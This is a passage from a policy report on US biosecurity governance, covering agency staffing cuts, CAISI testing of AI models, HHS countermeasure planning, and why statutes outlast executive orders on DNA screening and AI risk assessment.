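- HHS: the administration's 2026 budget proposed eliminating some ASPR programmes and moving others elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). ASPR still had an interim leader in July 2026, when a Senate committee planned to consider a nominee, Sean Kaufman, as Holland & Knight reported.
- Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies: the administration broke up parts of both that dealt with biological threats, former officials told the Washington Post.
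- The White House: about 30 people worked on biosecurity there at the end of Biden's term, but at times under Trump nobody did so full-time.

The White House team under Biden coordinated agencies with overlapping responsibilities. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) recommends restoring White House capacity and updating national strategies. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. One such trigger could require HHS to review its countermeasures within a fixed time if a model crossed a set threshold in a CAISI test.

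The strongest arrangement would probably have CAISI test models, HHS plan the medical response, and the White House make sure each uses the other's work.

### What a statute adds to an executive order

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and its main advantage is speed. Biden's order led to a government assessment about nine months after members of Congress introduced the 2023 bills, while Congress has passed neither in more than three years.

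A later president can cancel an order just as quickly, and Biden's lasted less than 15 months. A statute stays in force until it expires or Congress changes it. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*, one former official said the Trump administration's staff cuts had hurt its ability to make policy with "staying power". A White House official said the administration was strengthening Biden-era biosecurity policy, which the official called limited.

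A statute can also cover more people than an order, which mainly directs agencies and sets conditions for people who take federal money. The November 2026 policy therefore does not bind every buyer of synthetic DNA, but Congress could extend the rules to privately funded buyers and set penalties. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain listed pathogens and toxins, is currently the only part of federal biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable legal penalties.

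Neither 2023 AI bill would have used this wider power over companies, but each would have created a duty that a later president could not cancel alone.

A legal duty does not guarantee that the work gets done on time. ASPR delivered one of its yearly countermeasure budget plans in March 2024 and the next in July 2026, so it appears to have skipped the plan due in March 2025 and delivered the one due in March 2026 four months late. The administration also closed the White House pandemic office, which Congress had established by law, and reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak.

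The budget plan still shows that a legal duty can lead an agency to act. ASPR eventually published the plan and cited the section of the law that required it. The risk assessment bill would have been harder to enforce because it set no deadline and required no report.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could put the two 2026 policies into law, write its own alternative, or leave the issue to the executive branch and supervise its work. Detailed screening rules in a statute could be hard to update as AI improves. Congress could avoid this by making the duty to screen permanent and leaving the technical standards to NIST. But if it enacted the two policies unchanged, AI developers would still have no general duty to test their models, and HHS would still have no duty to plan for an AI-assisted attack.
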